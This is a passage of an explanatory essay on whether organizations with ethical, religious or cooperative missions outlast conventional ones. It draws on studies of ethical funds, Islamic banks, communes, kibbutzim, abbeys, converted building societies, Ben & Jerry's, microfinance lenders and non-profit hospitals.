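| ESG rating (0 to 100) | 64.6 | 59.8 |
| Number of scandals | 5.08 | 4.42 |
| of which environmental | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| of which social | 3.11 | 2.84 |
| of which about governance | 1.89 | 1.46 |

Ethical funds held companies with better ratings and about 15% more scandals. The extra scandals involved social and governance problems, with no significant difference in environmental ones. One possible reason is that companies improve their ratings to make up for a scandal or protect themselves from the next one, and funds that rely on ratings then buy them. Another is that highly rated companies may tend to be large, and journalists write more about large companies. A separate score for bad publicity showed no significant difference between the two groups, so the extra scandals are only weak evidence that ethical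 funds own worse companies, and better evidence that a higher rating doesn't mean fewer scandals.

The finding also doesn't show that the funds broke their rules. A fund that excludes tobacco and weapons can own a bank that cheats its customers and still keep its promises. The finding matters more for funds that promise to favor responsible companies, because that promise is an added goal rather than a strict rule. The fund studies mostly mix the two types, so the small average cost may partly come from funds that give up very little.

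Religious funds are a better test of a binding rule because most of them exclude whole industries, such as alcohol and gambling. They were more likely to disappear than other ethical funds. That could mean strict rules are costly, but religious funds also have fewer potential customers, and the exit study found that small funds close more often whatever they exclude.

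## Do religious enterprises outlast secular ones?

Religious investment funds closed more often than other ethical funds, but their investors have little in common except a list of excluded industries. In a commune or a monastery, religion also affects who joins, how hard they work and whether they stay when money is short, and these effects could make up for the disadvantages of the rules. The best evidence comes from Islamic banks, which compete with conventional banks in the same countries and publish similar accounts.

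### What replaces interest

Islamic law forbids *riba*, usually defined as interest or excessive interest, as well as speculation and the financing of goods such as alcohol. It also requires every transaction to involve a real asset. *Islamic vs. Conventional Banking* (Beck, Demirguc-Kunt and Merrouche, 2013) describes how banks make a profit within these rules. Under a *mudaraba* contract, the bank provides the money, an entrepreneur does the work, and they split the profit in a ratio agreed in advance. Suppose a bank puts $100,000 into a bakery for 40% of the profit. If the bakery earns $20,000, the bank receives $8,000. If it loses $20,000, the bank bears the whole loss, while a conventional lender could still demand its money back with interest.

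Under a *murabaha* contract, the bank buys something a customer wants, such as a delivery van, and resells it to the customer at a higher price, payable in installments. The bank can also buy the van and lease it out. Depositors may hold accounts that pay a share of the bank's profits instead of interest and can lose money in a bad year.

These rules could make a bank safer or riskier. Depositors who share losses protect the bank's capital, but they may withdraw their money when returns fall. The bank also has fewer ways to raise cash quickly. It can't use derivatives to protect itself against inflation, and the price in a murabaha contract stays fixed when other prices rise.

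### How often Islamic banks fail

In *A Survival Analysis of Islamic and Conventional Banks*, Pappas, Ongena and colleagues (2016) followed 421 banks in 20 countries of the Middle East, Asia and nearby regions from 1995 to 2010. Of the 106 Islamic banks, 8 failed, compared with 89 of the 315 conventional ones. Islamic banks were younger on average, so the raw totals exaggerate the gap. Allowing for age, Pappas and colleagues estimate that 91% of Islamic banks and 84% of conventional ones last more than 20 years, and that 86% and 77% last more than 30.

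They then used the Cox model with three different sets of information from the banks' accounts. Each version also adjusted for economic growth, inflation, the concentration of the banking market and other differences between countries. Their estimates imply these hazard ratios for Islamic banks:

| What the model holds constant from the accounts | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
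| Balance sheet, such as total assets | 0.38 | 0.15 to 0.95 |
| Income and costs, such as net income | 0.59 | 0.24 to 1.45 |
| Financial ratios, such as capital to assets | 0.37 | 0.13 to 1.05 |

All three ratios are lower than the 0.71 for Uruguay's cooperatives, but the intervals are very wide because few Islamic banks failed. Only the first interval excludes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. Pappas and colleagues also modeled the Islamic banks separately and found, surprisingly, that more capital raised their risk of failure. That model estimates seven effects from eight failures, so the finding deserves little weight.

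Indonesia and Turkey, which both had banking crises in this period, account for 115 of the 315 conventional banks but only 5 of the 106 Islamic ones, so the raw comparison is unfair to conventional banks. The Cox estimates are more reliable because they adjust for differences between countries, but the sample has only one Islamic bank in Indonesia, which gives little basis for comparison there.

Islamic banks' survival advantage came mainly from small banks, while large Islamic and conventional banks survived about equally well. Pappas and colleagues suggest this is because governments rescue large banks of either kind. But they count a government's injection of capital as a failure, so rescues should have raised the recorded failure rate of large banks.

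Pappas and colleagues also count mergers and acquisitions as failures. These are less common among Islamic banks, so including them may exaggerate the Islamic banks' advantage. They report that excluding mergers and acquisitions did not change their main findings, but they give no figures.

### Why measures of stability disagree

Beck and colleagues studied 510 banks, 88 of them Islamic, in 22 countries from 1995 to 2009. Instead of counting failures, they estimated how close each bank was to insolvency, using the z-score:

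z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) / standard deviation of the return on assets

The z-score is how many standard deviations a bank's profits would have to fall below their average to wipe out its capital. A bank with a 1% return, 11% capital and a standard deviation of 0.5 points scores 24. A bank with a 2% return, 18% capital and a standard deviation of 1 point scores 20, so it looks less safe despite having more capital.

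Islamic banks in this sample had more capital and higher returns than conventional banks, but their returns varied more and their average z-score was lower. When Beck and colleagues compared banks in the same country and year, they found no significant difference in z-scores. Islamic banks had 1.2 points more capital and 2.1 points fewer bad loans, though both differences were only marginally significant. They also spent 6.5 points more of their income on running costs.

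In Pappas and colleagues' sample, Islamic banks had a higher average z-score. But when they added failed banks to an analysis of survivors, the Islamic banks' advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the z-score is a poor guide to failure. Banks that later failed had an average z-score of 36, against 17 for the survivors. A few extreme values may explain part of this odd result. Counting acquired banks as failures may also explain part of it, since a bank with plenty of capital is attractive to buyers.

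The z-score may also understate the safety of Islamic banks, because it ignores the losses that depositors can absorb. The evidence suggests that small Islamic banks disappear less often than small conventional ones, but it is much weaker on whether they are further from insolvency.

Aliyu and Mohd Yusof (2017), in *A Panel Survival Analysis for Islamic Banks*, found that liquidity and the quality of a bank's assets help predict survival among Islamic banks in 24 countries. Their study included no conventional banks, so it can't settle the disagreement.

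### How much the ban on interest costs

Critics charge that many Islamic contracts copy interest under another name. Suppose a customer needs a $20,000 van. A conventional bank lends the money for a year at 8% and collects $21,600. An Islamic bank buys the van for $20,000 and sells it to the customer for $21,600, payable in a year. The Islamic bank briefly owns the van, but the customer pays the same amount on the same date in both cases.

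Beck and colleagues cite a 2009 study of Malaysia by Chong and Liu, which found that little of the Islamic banks' financing shared profits and losses, and that returns on Islamic deposits closely followed the interest on conventional ones. Feisal Khan found much the same at large Islamic banks in several countries. One explanation is that courts in many of these countries enforce contracts poorly. A bank that shares profits has to trust the entrepreneur's accounts, while one that resells a van only has to collect a fixed sum.

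If Islamic banks mostly offer the equivalent of interest-bearing loans, their survival is weak evidence that an organization can give up a major source of profit. The ban still raises their costs, since they need more complicated contracts and scholars to check them. In Beck and colleagues' sample, the average bank spent 42% of its income on running costs. Spending another 6.5 percentage points would reduce the remaining income by about 11%. Customers may cover some of this, because Islamic banks in the other study earned an average margin of 6.6% on their assets, against 4.1% for conventional banks. But Pappas and colleagues think the higher margin comes from financing large projects such as infrastructure and real estate.

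Other Islamic rules have more effect on the business. Islamic banks have trouble raising cash at short notice, so they keep more of it, with liquid assets equal to 56% of deposits, against 40% at conventional banks. Holding more cash lowers their profits in good years but helps them in bad ones. Beck and colleagues found that during local banking crises, Islamic banks had fewer bad loans than conventional banks and cut lending less. This fits the earlier example of a bank that refuses risky loans.

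### Communes and costly rules

Unlike a bank, a commune shares its income among its members, so they can stop working and live on what the others produce. Suppose twenty people each produce 100 a year and share everything equally. If one stops working, that person still gets 95. If half stop, everyone gets 50, and members who could earn 80 elsewhere will leave.

Strict rules can keep out people who do not intend to work. Suppose the commune bans alcohol and private property and requires long hours of worship. A believer may feel these rules as a loss of only 10 and still prefer the commune's 100 to 80 outside. Someone who wants free meals may feel them as a loss of 60, which cuts the benefit of joining from 95 to 35. If his life outside is worth 50, he will stay away. Rules screen people this way only if they burden an uncommitted person more than a committed one.

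Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this idea, known as the costly signaling theory of religion, on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They counted the sacrifices and rituals each commune demanded, such as giving up tobacco or certain foods. Religious communes had more than twice as many of these rules as secular ones, and the more rules a religious commune had, the longer it tended to last. The number of rules made no difference in secular communes. The theory can explain this contrast, because a ban on coffee with no sacred meaning is about equally annoying to everyone, so it does not separate the committed from the rest.

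Richard Sosis had earlier compared about 200 communes and found that secular ones were up to four times as likely as religious ones to dissolve in a given year. If 20% of secular communes and 5% of religious ones closed each year, 11% of the secular communes and 60% of the religious ones would remain after ten years. This example uses the top of his estimate, but the gap is much larger than any difference between cooperatives and conventional firms.

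The evidence on rules has two weaknesses. A commune that lasts for decades has more time to add rules, so some of its rules may result from its long life. Historians also know a commune's rules only if somebody wrote them down, and people probably wrote less about communes that collapsed within months. Strict rules can also shorten a commune's life by limiting who will join. The Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect, maintained villages for generations, but they depended on converts and had dwindled to a handful of members by the twenty-first century.

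Modern communes do not show the same pattern. *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, by Bader, Mencken and Parker, analyzed which of 454 American communes that existed in 1995 survived the following years. Religion had no significant direct effect on survival after the study controlled for a commune's size, age and whether it owned its land. The paper notes that most earlier researchers had compared religious and secular communes without such controls.

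Their result doesn't refute the earlier one. If religion helps a commune grow, buy land and last longer, controlling for size, land and age removes much of religion's effect. The secular communes in the 1995 list had also survived their riskiest years, and the weakest had presumably closed. A fairer test would follow religious and secular communes from their founding.

### Religious and secular kibbutzim

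Kibbutzim, Israel's communal settlements, allow a closer comparison because religious and secular ones have similar economies and operate under the same laws. Ruffle and Sosis (2003) tested how well their members cooperate. Two anonymous members of the same kibbutz each decided how much to take from an envelope of 100 shekels. If they asked for more than 100 in total, they got nothing. Otherwise, the researchers increased the remainder by half and split it between them.

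Each shekel left in the envelope is worth 0.75 shekels to each player. If both leave everything, each gets 75. If one takes 50 and the other takes nothing, the first gets 87.50 and the second gets 37.50. A player who expects their partner to hold back always earns more by taking more, so the amount players leave measures cooperation.

In the experiment, men from religious kibbutzim took less than anyone else. They pray together daily, a duty the women there don't have, although the women share their beliefs and live under the same rules. In secular kibbutzim, men and women behaved alike. This suggests that the shared ritual itself builds cooperation, but the experiment didn't assign people to pray, and more cooperative men may attend more often.

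The game can't show that religious kibbutzim last longer, and closure rates would be a poor test. Few kibbutzim of either kind have closed, partly because the government and the banks wrote off much of the movement's debt after a financial crisis in the 1980s. Many of the secular ones did, however, give up equal sharing.

### Benedictine abbeys

Monasteries have the longest records. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers all 133 known Benedictine abbeys in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, which had an average lifetime of 604 years. Counting years only from 1000 onward, leaving out temporary closures and treating a refounded abbey as a new one gives 150 foundations with an average lifetime of 463 years.

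| What happened to the abbey | Share of foundations | Average lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | 17% | Not reported |
| Closed by outside events, such as the Reformation | 53% | 568 |
| Closed voluntarily | 4% | 540 |
| Closed after mismanagement | 13% | 387 |
| Lost to failures of control, including takeovers | 7% | 313 |
| Became a collegiate church | 6% | 325 |

The abbeys in the last row became collegiate churches, whose clergy could own private property, so they survived by dropping one of their central rules. Rost and colleagues class the last three rows as failures of governance. These 40 failures, about 26% of all foundations, occurred over roughly 69,000 combined years of abbey life, or one for every 1,700 years that an abbey was open. Even including closures caused by outside events, the hazard was about 0.2% a year, compared with nearly 8% for American businesses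 in their tenth year.

They attribute this record to how abbeys choose their monks and supervise their leaders. A candidate lives in the abbey for a few months, spends a year as a novice, and takes temporary vows for three years. The other monks vote on whether to admit him for life. They also elect the abbot and vote on major business decisions. Every four or five years, monks from other abbeys inspect the finances, the discipline and the relations between the monks and their superiors.

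These practices may well help, but the study can't show how much without a comparison to monasteries that had no elections or inspections, because all its abbeys had similar practices. No abbey in the data has failed through bad governance since 1862, which Rost and colleagues take as a sign that governance has become efficient. But only about 25 of the foundations are still open. At the historical rate, a group that size would have about two such failures in 146 years, and a roughly one in eight chance of having none.

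The share of governance failures also understates how many abbeys were badly run. When the rulers of Bavaria and its neighbors dissolved the monasteries at the start of the nineteenth century, they closed badly run abbeys along with good ones, before the bad ones could fail on their own. Rost and colleagues acknowledge that the wealth of some abbeys may also have helped turn rulers against them.

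### A restaurant chain that closes on Sundays

Chick-fil-A, a chain of chicken restaurants, has closed on Sundays since its founder, a devout Baptist, opened his first restaurant in 1946. It is one of the largest restaurant chains in the United States, and its average restaurant sells more than the average McDonald's. Admirers sometimes cite it as proof that a religious rule is good for business.

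Closing on Sundays probably costs the chain money. Suppose a restaurant could sell $1,000 worth of food every day. If a third of its Sunday customers come on another day instead, closing on Sunday loses $667 of sales. If 35 cents of each extra dollar would have been profit, the restaurant gives up $233 of profit a week, or 3.3% of the $7,000 it could have sold. A chain with a strong brand can absorb that, and the family that owns this one has no outside shareholders to object. The rule may also help the chain recruit people who want a fixed day off, which would lower the cost.

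One success is almost no evidence of the rule's effect. Suppose 1,000 restaurant founders had closed on Sundays, and the rule had halved their chance of building a national chain from 1 in 250 to 1 in 500. About two of them would still have built one, and those two would be far better known than the other 998.

### Belief, protection and captive customers

The evidence that screening out freeloaders helps organizations survive is strongest where members share an income, because a freeloader does the most damage there. Communes screened members with rules, and abbeys with years of probation. Screening explains little about Islamic banks, since anyone can open an account, and Chick-fil-A's Sunday closing doesn't screen its customers.

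Trust may matter more for the banks. Beck and colleagues cite research on Pakistan by Baele, Farooq and Ongena, who found that the same borrower was less likely to default on an Islamic loan than on a conventional loan from the same bank. Differences between religious and non-religious borrowers can't explain this, because both loans went to the same borrower. Secular organizations can benefit from trust too. Pappas and colleagues mention research finding that Norwegian savings banks are more likely to survive in communities with strong civic ties.

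Abbeys and communes have cheap labor because their members work for their keep. If wages are normally 40% of revenue and monks cost half as much as employees, an abbey saves 20% of revenue, enough to pay for a very expensive rule. Islamic banks have no such saving, and their running costs are higher than their rivals'.

State protection is hard to separate from belief as a reason religious enterprises survive. Iran has only Islamic banks, so the 15 Iranian banks in the failure study had no conventional rivals. But they don't explain the whole difference in failure rates. Even if none of the eight Islamic banks that failed was Iranian, leaving Iran out would raise the failure rate of Islamic banks only from 8% to 9%, against 28% for conventional banks. Abbeys depended more on rulers, who let them keep their land for centuries and then took it away.

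A religious enterprise could also survive because its customers have nowhere else to go. A Muslim who refuses interest can't move savings to a conventional account, and in Pakistan deposits grew faster at Islamic banks than at conventional ones, even during the global financial crisis. But many depositors do seem willing to leave. When an Islamic bank's investments do badly, it often gives up part of its own profit so that its depositors earn about as much as they would elsewhere, which it would have no reason to do if they couldn't leave.

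## When do organizations survive by giving up their mission?

The Benedictine abbeys that became collegiate churches stayed open by dropping a central rule, and most survival studies would count them as successes. Organizations mainly lose their missions by changing the terms of membership, selling to an outside owner, moving to richer customers, or copying their rivals. Competition causes some of these changes, but a sudden crisis or the owners' chance to make money is often the better explanation, and some organizations that gave up their mission did not last long afterward.

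### Hiring workers instead of admitting members

The economist Avner Ben-Ner argued in the 1980s that successful cooperatives tend to turn themselves into ordinary firms. Suppose a cooperative has ten members who each add $60,000 a year to its income, while the going wage for the same work is $40,000. When a member retires, the others can admit a new member, who will take an equal share, or hire someone for $40,000 and keep the difference. If m of the ten workers are members, each member earns $40,000 + $200,000/m, which rises as m falls.

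| Members | Hired workers | Income per member |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | $60,000 |
| 9 | 1 | $62,222 |
| 5 | 5 | $80,000 |
| 2 | 8 | $140,000 |
| 1 | 9 | $240,000 |

Members don't have to expel anyone, because they can replace those who retire with employees. The temptation to do so grows with each retirement. If they keep doing this, the last member ends up owning a firm with nine employees. A cooperative whose workers add only $40,000 each gains nothing by hiring employees, so on this argument successful cooperatives are most at risk.

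In a later theoretical paper, *The life cycle of worker-owned firms in market economies*, Ben-Ner (1988) linked these changes to the business cycle. Workers often take over conventional firms in recessions, and many of the resulting cooperatives become conventional again in booms. He also described a weaker, opposite tendency for cooperatives to form during long periods of rising living standards and dissolve during periods of decline.

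Most of the evidence contradicts his prediction. *The Viability of Employee-Owned Firms* tested it on French producer cooperatives from 1970 to 1979 and found no sign of it in the proportion of hired workers, or in productivity, profitability or equipment per worker. *Survivability and Degeneration in Employee-Owned Firms*, also using French data, reached the same conclusion but found that the firms' finances became less efficient with age. In Uruguay, Burdín's survival result barely changed when he checked for such hiring, but the tax limit on hired workers there gives members less to gain from it than in the example. Israel's cooperatives, which employed many non-members, fit the theory better.

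The French study could miss the clearest cases of cooperatives giving up their mission, because a cooperative that had converted outright would no longer be on the list the study used. It is still good evidence that firms that remained cooperatives did not gradually come to rely more on non-member employees.

Members may turn down the extra money because they believe in the cooperative. GEO, a publication on cooperatives, describes research by Chris Cornforth, who thinks cooperatives can grow and add layers of management while staying democratic, as long as members keep a shared ideology. That is plausible but hard to test, because members may express less belief in it after they start hiring.

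### Kibbutzim after the debt crisis

Most kibbutzim kept their members but changed the terms of membership. Until the 1980s, nearly all of them gave every member the same income, whatever their job. Many had borrowed heavily when inflation of about 400% a year made debts cheap to repay. In 1985 the government brought inflation under control, real interest rates became very high, and many kibbutzim could not repay their loans.

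The crisis hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, and Abramitzky (2007) used this difference in *The Limits of Equality* to study what sustains equal sharing. The most productive members were the most likely to leave. Richer kibbutzim lost fewer people and kept more equality, because members who left gave up their share of the common wealth.

Suppose half of a kibbutz's 100 members produce 140 a year each and the other half 60, so everyone receives 100. The houses, dining hall and other common property are worth another 50 a year to each member. A productive member gets 150 by staying and 140 by leaving, so he stays. If a debt crisis cuts the value of the common property to 10, he gets only 110 by staying, so he leaves. Once half of the productive members have gone, the equal share falls from 100 to 87, which gives the remaining productive members more reason to leave.

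The kibbutz can keep its productive members by sharing less. If members keep 80% of what they produce and split the rest equally, a productive member receives 112 + 20 + 10 = 142 and stays. A less productive one receives 78, compared with 110 under equal sharing.

Most kibbutzim have done something like this. According to Stanford Magazine, the most common arrangement now is to pay members market wages for their jobs and put part of the higher incomes into a common pool. Kibbutz Negba went 15 years without a new member, then nearly doubled its membership after reforms of this kind. One kibbutz can't show how much the reforms helped in general, and a magazine is more likely to pick one that recovered.

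The debt crisis set off the kibbutzim's move away from equal sharing by making it harder to keep productive members, who could earn more elsewhere in the economy. The founders' departure probably contributed too, since Abramitzky found that ideology helps to sustain equality, and the founders' children and grandchildren were generally less idealistic. Reformed kibbutzim have kept part of the mission, because they still share more than most employers or towns do, so most of them would be hard to class as having either kept or lost it.

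### Building societies that became banks

A British building society takes in savings and lends them as mortgages, and its savers and borrowers own it. Between 1989 and 2000, ten societies became shareholder-owned banks or merged into such a bank, according to *Mergers and conversions* by the Building Societies Association, their trade association.

Members voted to convert because they profited from it. Suppose a society with a million members and £1 billion in reserves converts and gives its members shares worth that much. Each member receives £1,000. If the new bank then charges 0.25 percentage points more on mortgages to pay its shareholders, a member with a £50,000 mortgage pays an extra £125 a year. She is better off for eight years, or permanently if she moves her mortgage to another society. Most of the people who built up the reserves have died or closed their accounts, and future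 members have no vote. This resembles the horizon problem of worker cooperatives, except that building society members can take out the whole value of the institution at once.

The payouts totalled about £35 billion, according to The CFO, a magazine for finance directors. It reported that four of the biggest converts gave much the same reasons for converting, mainly access to outside capital and wider powers to do business. The largest, Halifax, was soon planning to return £1 billion to its shareholders, which is hard to reconcile with a need for capital.

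| Society | Year of conversion | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | Now part of Santander |
| Halifax | 1997 | Rescued, now part of Lloyds |
| Woolwich | 1997 | Bought by Barclays |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Rescued, now part of Santander |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | Collapsed and nationalized |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | Mortgages nationalized in 2008, savings moved to Santander |

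None of the ten building societies that became banks is still independent. Societies that never converted often lost their independence too. Their number fell from over 100 to around 50 in about fifteen years, mostly through mergers. If each converted bank had an even chance of staying independent, and their fates were unrelated, the chance of all ten losing their independence would be about one in a thousand. But several needed rescue in the same financial crisis, so the record is weaker evidence against conversion than it would be if their fates had been unrelated.

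Conversion contributed to at least one collapse. As a bank, Northern Rock could borrow far more from the financial markets than the law allows a building society to, and it ran out of money when those markets froze in 2007. The borrowing limit had restricted the growth of both Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley during the boom, but it would have protected them in the crash. *From demutualisation to meltdown* (2009) traces how the two lenders changed their business after converting.

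Competition did not force building societies to convert into banks. Nationwide's management narrowly defeated several attempts by members to convert it in the late 1990s, as Prosser recounts in *Comeuppance for carpetbaggers*, and it is still a building society. Another survivor, the Coventry, bought the Co-operative Bank in 2025. Customers of the converted banks seem to have done worse. A parliamentary inquiry found that savers got lower rates and borrowers paid higher ones, according to the writer Paul Gosling. The best explanation for the conversions is that the members who voted for them made money.

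### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever and Magnum

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield opened their first ice cream shop in Vermont in 1978. Ben & Jerry's later gave 7.5% of its profits to a charitable foundation and bought ingredients from suppliers that employed disadvantaged people. When it needed money for a new plant in 1984, the founders sold shares only to Vermont residents because they feared venture capitalists would take control. The multinational Unilever bought the company in 2000 for $326 million.

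Page and Katz (2010) argue in *Freezing Out Ben & Jerry* that the law did not force Ben & Jerry's board to accept the highest bid, although many people who run companies with a social mission believe it did. The company already had takeover defenses, and they consider the risk that a court would have held the directors liable for refusing "vanishingly small". A lawyer's reply on TriplePundit points out that the shares had been trading in the low $20s and that Unilever and another bidder, Dreyer's, were ready to pay much more. Both accounts suggest that the shareholders' gain drove the sale. Page and Katz add that founders, like outsiders, can threaten a mission, because their own commitment can weaken over the years.

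The merger agreement kept an independent board to look after the social mission and provided for continued charitable work. Ten years later, Page and Katz judged that much of Ben & Jerry's social character had survived, and that Unilever's size might even have helped the mission. But Brad Edmondson, in *New York Times Gives Unilever a Mister Softee*, reports that soon after the purchase Unilever changed popular recipes to save money without telling the independent board, and that the cherries in Cherry Garcia "tasted like rubber" for several years.

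The serious conflict began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In 2022 Unilever sold its Israeli ice cream business to a local company, which said it would keep selling there. Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in November 2024, accusing it of blocking statements in support of Palestinians. In March 2025 it accused Unilever of removing its chief executive, David Stever, over Ben & Jerry's activism, but Unilever said he had resigned. Greenfield left that September, complaining in a letter that the company had been "silenced, sidelined for fear of upsetting those in power", as Chapman (2025) reports in *Jerry quits Ben & Jerry's*.

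Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. That month Anuradha Mittal lost her post as chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board. She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and Magnum accuses her of having fostered a toxic culture. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the original lawsuit and part of an eighth. He found that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that days later the company named three new independent directors, whose appointment Cohen calls improper, and signaled that it would replace the foundation.

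The foundation now expects to close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding, though Magnum disputes this account. Ben & Jerry's had sales of more than $1 billion and growth of about 9% in the first nine months of the year, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns* (Brady, 2026). The company's chief executive still talks about fair trade sugar and campaigns for refugees. So Magnum has kept the parts of the mission that offend few customers, and the fight is over the parts that offend some customers or a government.

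The founders' departure can't explain this, because they gave up control in 2000 and the worst conflict came two decades later. The changes also caused Greenfield's departure, since he left in protest at them. The sale made the changes possible by giving final authority to people who had not chosen the mission and who bore the consequences when it caused trouble. The founders have been exploring a deal with an executive of the investment firm KKR to separate the brand from Magnum and give its employees stock (KSL's *Ben & Jerry's explores deal with KKR executive*).

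Other mission-driven brands did worse under large owners. Coca-Cola sold the juice maker Odwalla in 2020 and discontinued Honest Tea in 2022, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

### Lenders that move to richer borrowers

Microfinance institutions make small loans to poor people who have little to offer as security. Many began as charities, and they can drift from that mission without changing owners by lending to people who are less poor. These borrowers take larger loans, which are more profitable because a loan officer spends nearly as much time on a small loan as on a large one. Suppose a lender charges 25% a year, pays 10% a year for the money it lends, and spends $20 on paperwork and visits for a $100 loan and $30 for a $1,000 loan. If both loans are repaid in full after one year, the lender loses $5 on the small loan and makes $120 on the large one.

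| | $100 loan | $1,000 loan |
|---|---|---|
| Interest received | $25 | $250 |
| Cost of money | $10 | $100 |
| Staff and visits | $20 | $30 |
| Profit | −$5 | $120 |

The lender would have to charge the poorer borrower 30% just to break even.

Real lenders face this trade-off. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, in *Financial Performance and Outreach*, examined 124 microfinance institutions in 49 countries and found that lenders can serve the poor at a profit, but profit conflicts with serving the very poorest. They later studied 346 lenders with nearly 18 million borrowers. Repayment rates were high, but most lenders that concentrated on women and the poorest customers would have little appeal to investors seeking the highest profit. These lenders charged the highest fees in the sample and still struggled with the cost of handling tiny loans.

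A conflict of this kind gives lenders a reason to drift, but they don't necessarily do so. *Microfinance mission drift* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) covered lenders in 74 countries and found that the average loan had not grown in the industry as a whole. Lenders made larger loans when either their profit or their cost per customer was higher. A lender that cuts its costs can therefore keep its poor customers, and the effects of higher profits and lower costs seem to have roughly canceled out.

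Average loan size is also a doubtful measure of whether a lender has abandoned the poor. In the example, a lender with 900 small loans loses $4,500 a year, which it can cover by adding 38 large loans. This raises the average loan from $100 to $136, although the same 900 poor people are still borrowing. The average also rises when poor customers do well and borrow more the next time. Armendáriz and Szafarz argue that neither should count as drift, which leaves only cases where richer borrowers replace poor ones.

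Compartamos, a Mexican bank that lends to low-income women who run tiny businesses, became the most famous case of alleged mission drift. In April 2007 its insiders sold 30% of their holdings to the public. *Microfinance Meets the Market* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch 2009) reports that investors asked for 13 times as many shares as were on offer, and that the bank was soon worth $1.6 billion. At that price the shares sold were worth about $480 million. The money went to the sellers, so the bank did not have more to lend. Critics objected that the profits came from poor women who paid more than 80% a year in interest.

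The bank's customers were still poor, so by the usual measure it had not drifted from its mission. Its critics objected to how much of the gain went to the owners. *Mission Drift of Large MFIs?* (2010) defends such big lenders, pointing out that they reach most microfinance clients, serve a larger share of women and offer cheaper products than small lenders that may soon close. If a charity lends to 1,000 women at 40% interest and closes after five years, and a bank lends to a million at 80% for decades, it is not obvious which has served the mission better.

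Staff at microfinance lenders don't seem to gain from mission drift. Among 534 lenders, those with larger average loans returned less to employees in pay and less to the government in taxes (Serrano-Cinca, Fuertes-Callén and Cuéllar-Fernández, 2022, *The Relationship Between Microfinance Mission Drift and Financial Returns to Stakeholders*). Small loans need more staff for every dollar lent, which may explain part of this.

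### Hospitals that copy their neighbors

American hospitals offer the clearest case of competition, since non-profit, investor-owned and government hospitals often treat patients in the same town. The law professor Jill Horwitz studied more than 30 services in city hospitals from 1988 to 2000 and found that the three types specialized according to how profitable each service was. Investor-owned hospitals are more likely to offer heart surgery, which pays well, and less likely to offer emergency psychiatric care or treatment for drug addiction, which usually don't. Horwitz concluded that the types differed because they had different goals, not different access to capital.

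A non-profit hospital can fund its psychiatric ward with profits from heart surgery as long as its neighbors do the same. Suppose a town has 100 heart patients and 100 psychiatric patients a year, and its hospitals make $10,000 on each heart patient and lose $8,000 on each psychiatric patient. Two non-profit hospitals split both groups equally, so each earns $500,000 − $400,000 = $100,000. Then investors buy one of them and close its psychiatric ward. The remaining non-profit still has 50 heart patients but now has all 100 psychiatric patients, so it loses $300,000 a year. To avoid a loss, it has to turn away at least 38 psychiatric patients.

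*Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2011) found that between 1988 and 2005, rural non-profit hospitals with more investor-owned competitors offered more of the profitable services and fewer of the unprofitable ones. Non-profits were still more likely than investor-owned hospitals to offer unprofitable care, and they reacted less to changes in a service's profitability. A later study by Horwitz and Nichols, covering city hospitals from 2014 to 2019, found a similar effect on both non-profit and government hospitals (Healthcare Dive).

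Under one rival theory, non-profit hospitals try to provide as much care as possible for the whole community. If so, they should add psychiatric beds when a neighbor closes its own, but Horwitz and Nichols observed the opposite. However, investors choose where to buy hospitals, and they may prefer places where many patients want heart surgery and few need psychiatric care. In that case, the non-profits there would offer a more profitable mix of services even without the competition.

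An earlier paper, *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2007), found that a larger share of investor-owned hospitals had no significant effect on the profit margins of non-profit ones. Competition may never have threatened those margins, or the non-profits may have protected them by cutting unprofitable care, as in the example. The change in their services makes the second explanation more likely. A study of hospital closures would miss this change in services.

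### Counting drift as failure

If a share S of mission-constrained organizations survives, and a share d of those survivors has dropped the mission, then a share S × (1 − d) survives with its mission. When d = 1 − C/S, this share equals C, the survival rate of a conventional group, and dropped missions have cancelled the whole survival advantage. The table applies these formulas to four groups from earlier sections.

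| Group | Survived | Conventional group | Share of survivors whose drift would cancel the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| French worker cooperatives, 5 years | 76% | 61% | 20% |
| Italian worker buyouts, 5 years | 81% | 68% | 16% |
| Sustainable European funds, 10 years | 70% | 45.9% | 34% |
| Islamic banks, 20 years | 91% | 84% | 8% |

Islamic banks' survival advantage would disappear if only one surviving bank in twelve had in effect gone back to charging interest, and critics think far more have. Sustainable funds could have the largest share give up the mission before their advantage disappeared. Small yearly rates of giving up the mission also add up. With yearly exit rates of 7.1% for cooperatives and 10% for conventional firms, as in the Uruguayan example, cooperatives would lose their advantage if about 3.1% of the survivors gave up the mission each year (1 − 0.9/0.929).

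The comparison is a little unfair because a conventional firm has no mission to lose. It helps in judging whether a mission will last as long as an ordinary business does. The plain survival rate is more useful to a worker who mainly wants to keep a job.

No study yet measures mission drift across worker cooperatives, benefit corporations, ethical funds and religious enterprises. Company registers record whether a firm exists and in what legal form, and treat drift inconsistently. A study using them would count Ben & Jerry's as an exit in 2000, because Unilever bought it, but Allbirds as a survivor. A building society disappears from the list of societies the day it becomes a bank, even if the bank trades for another ten years.

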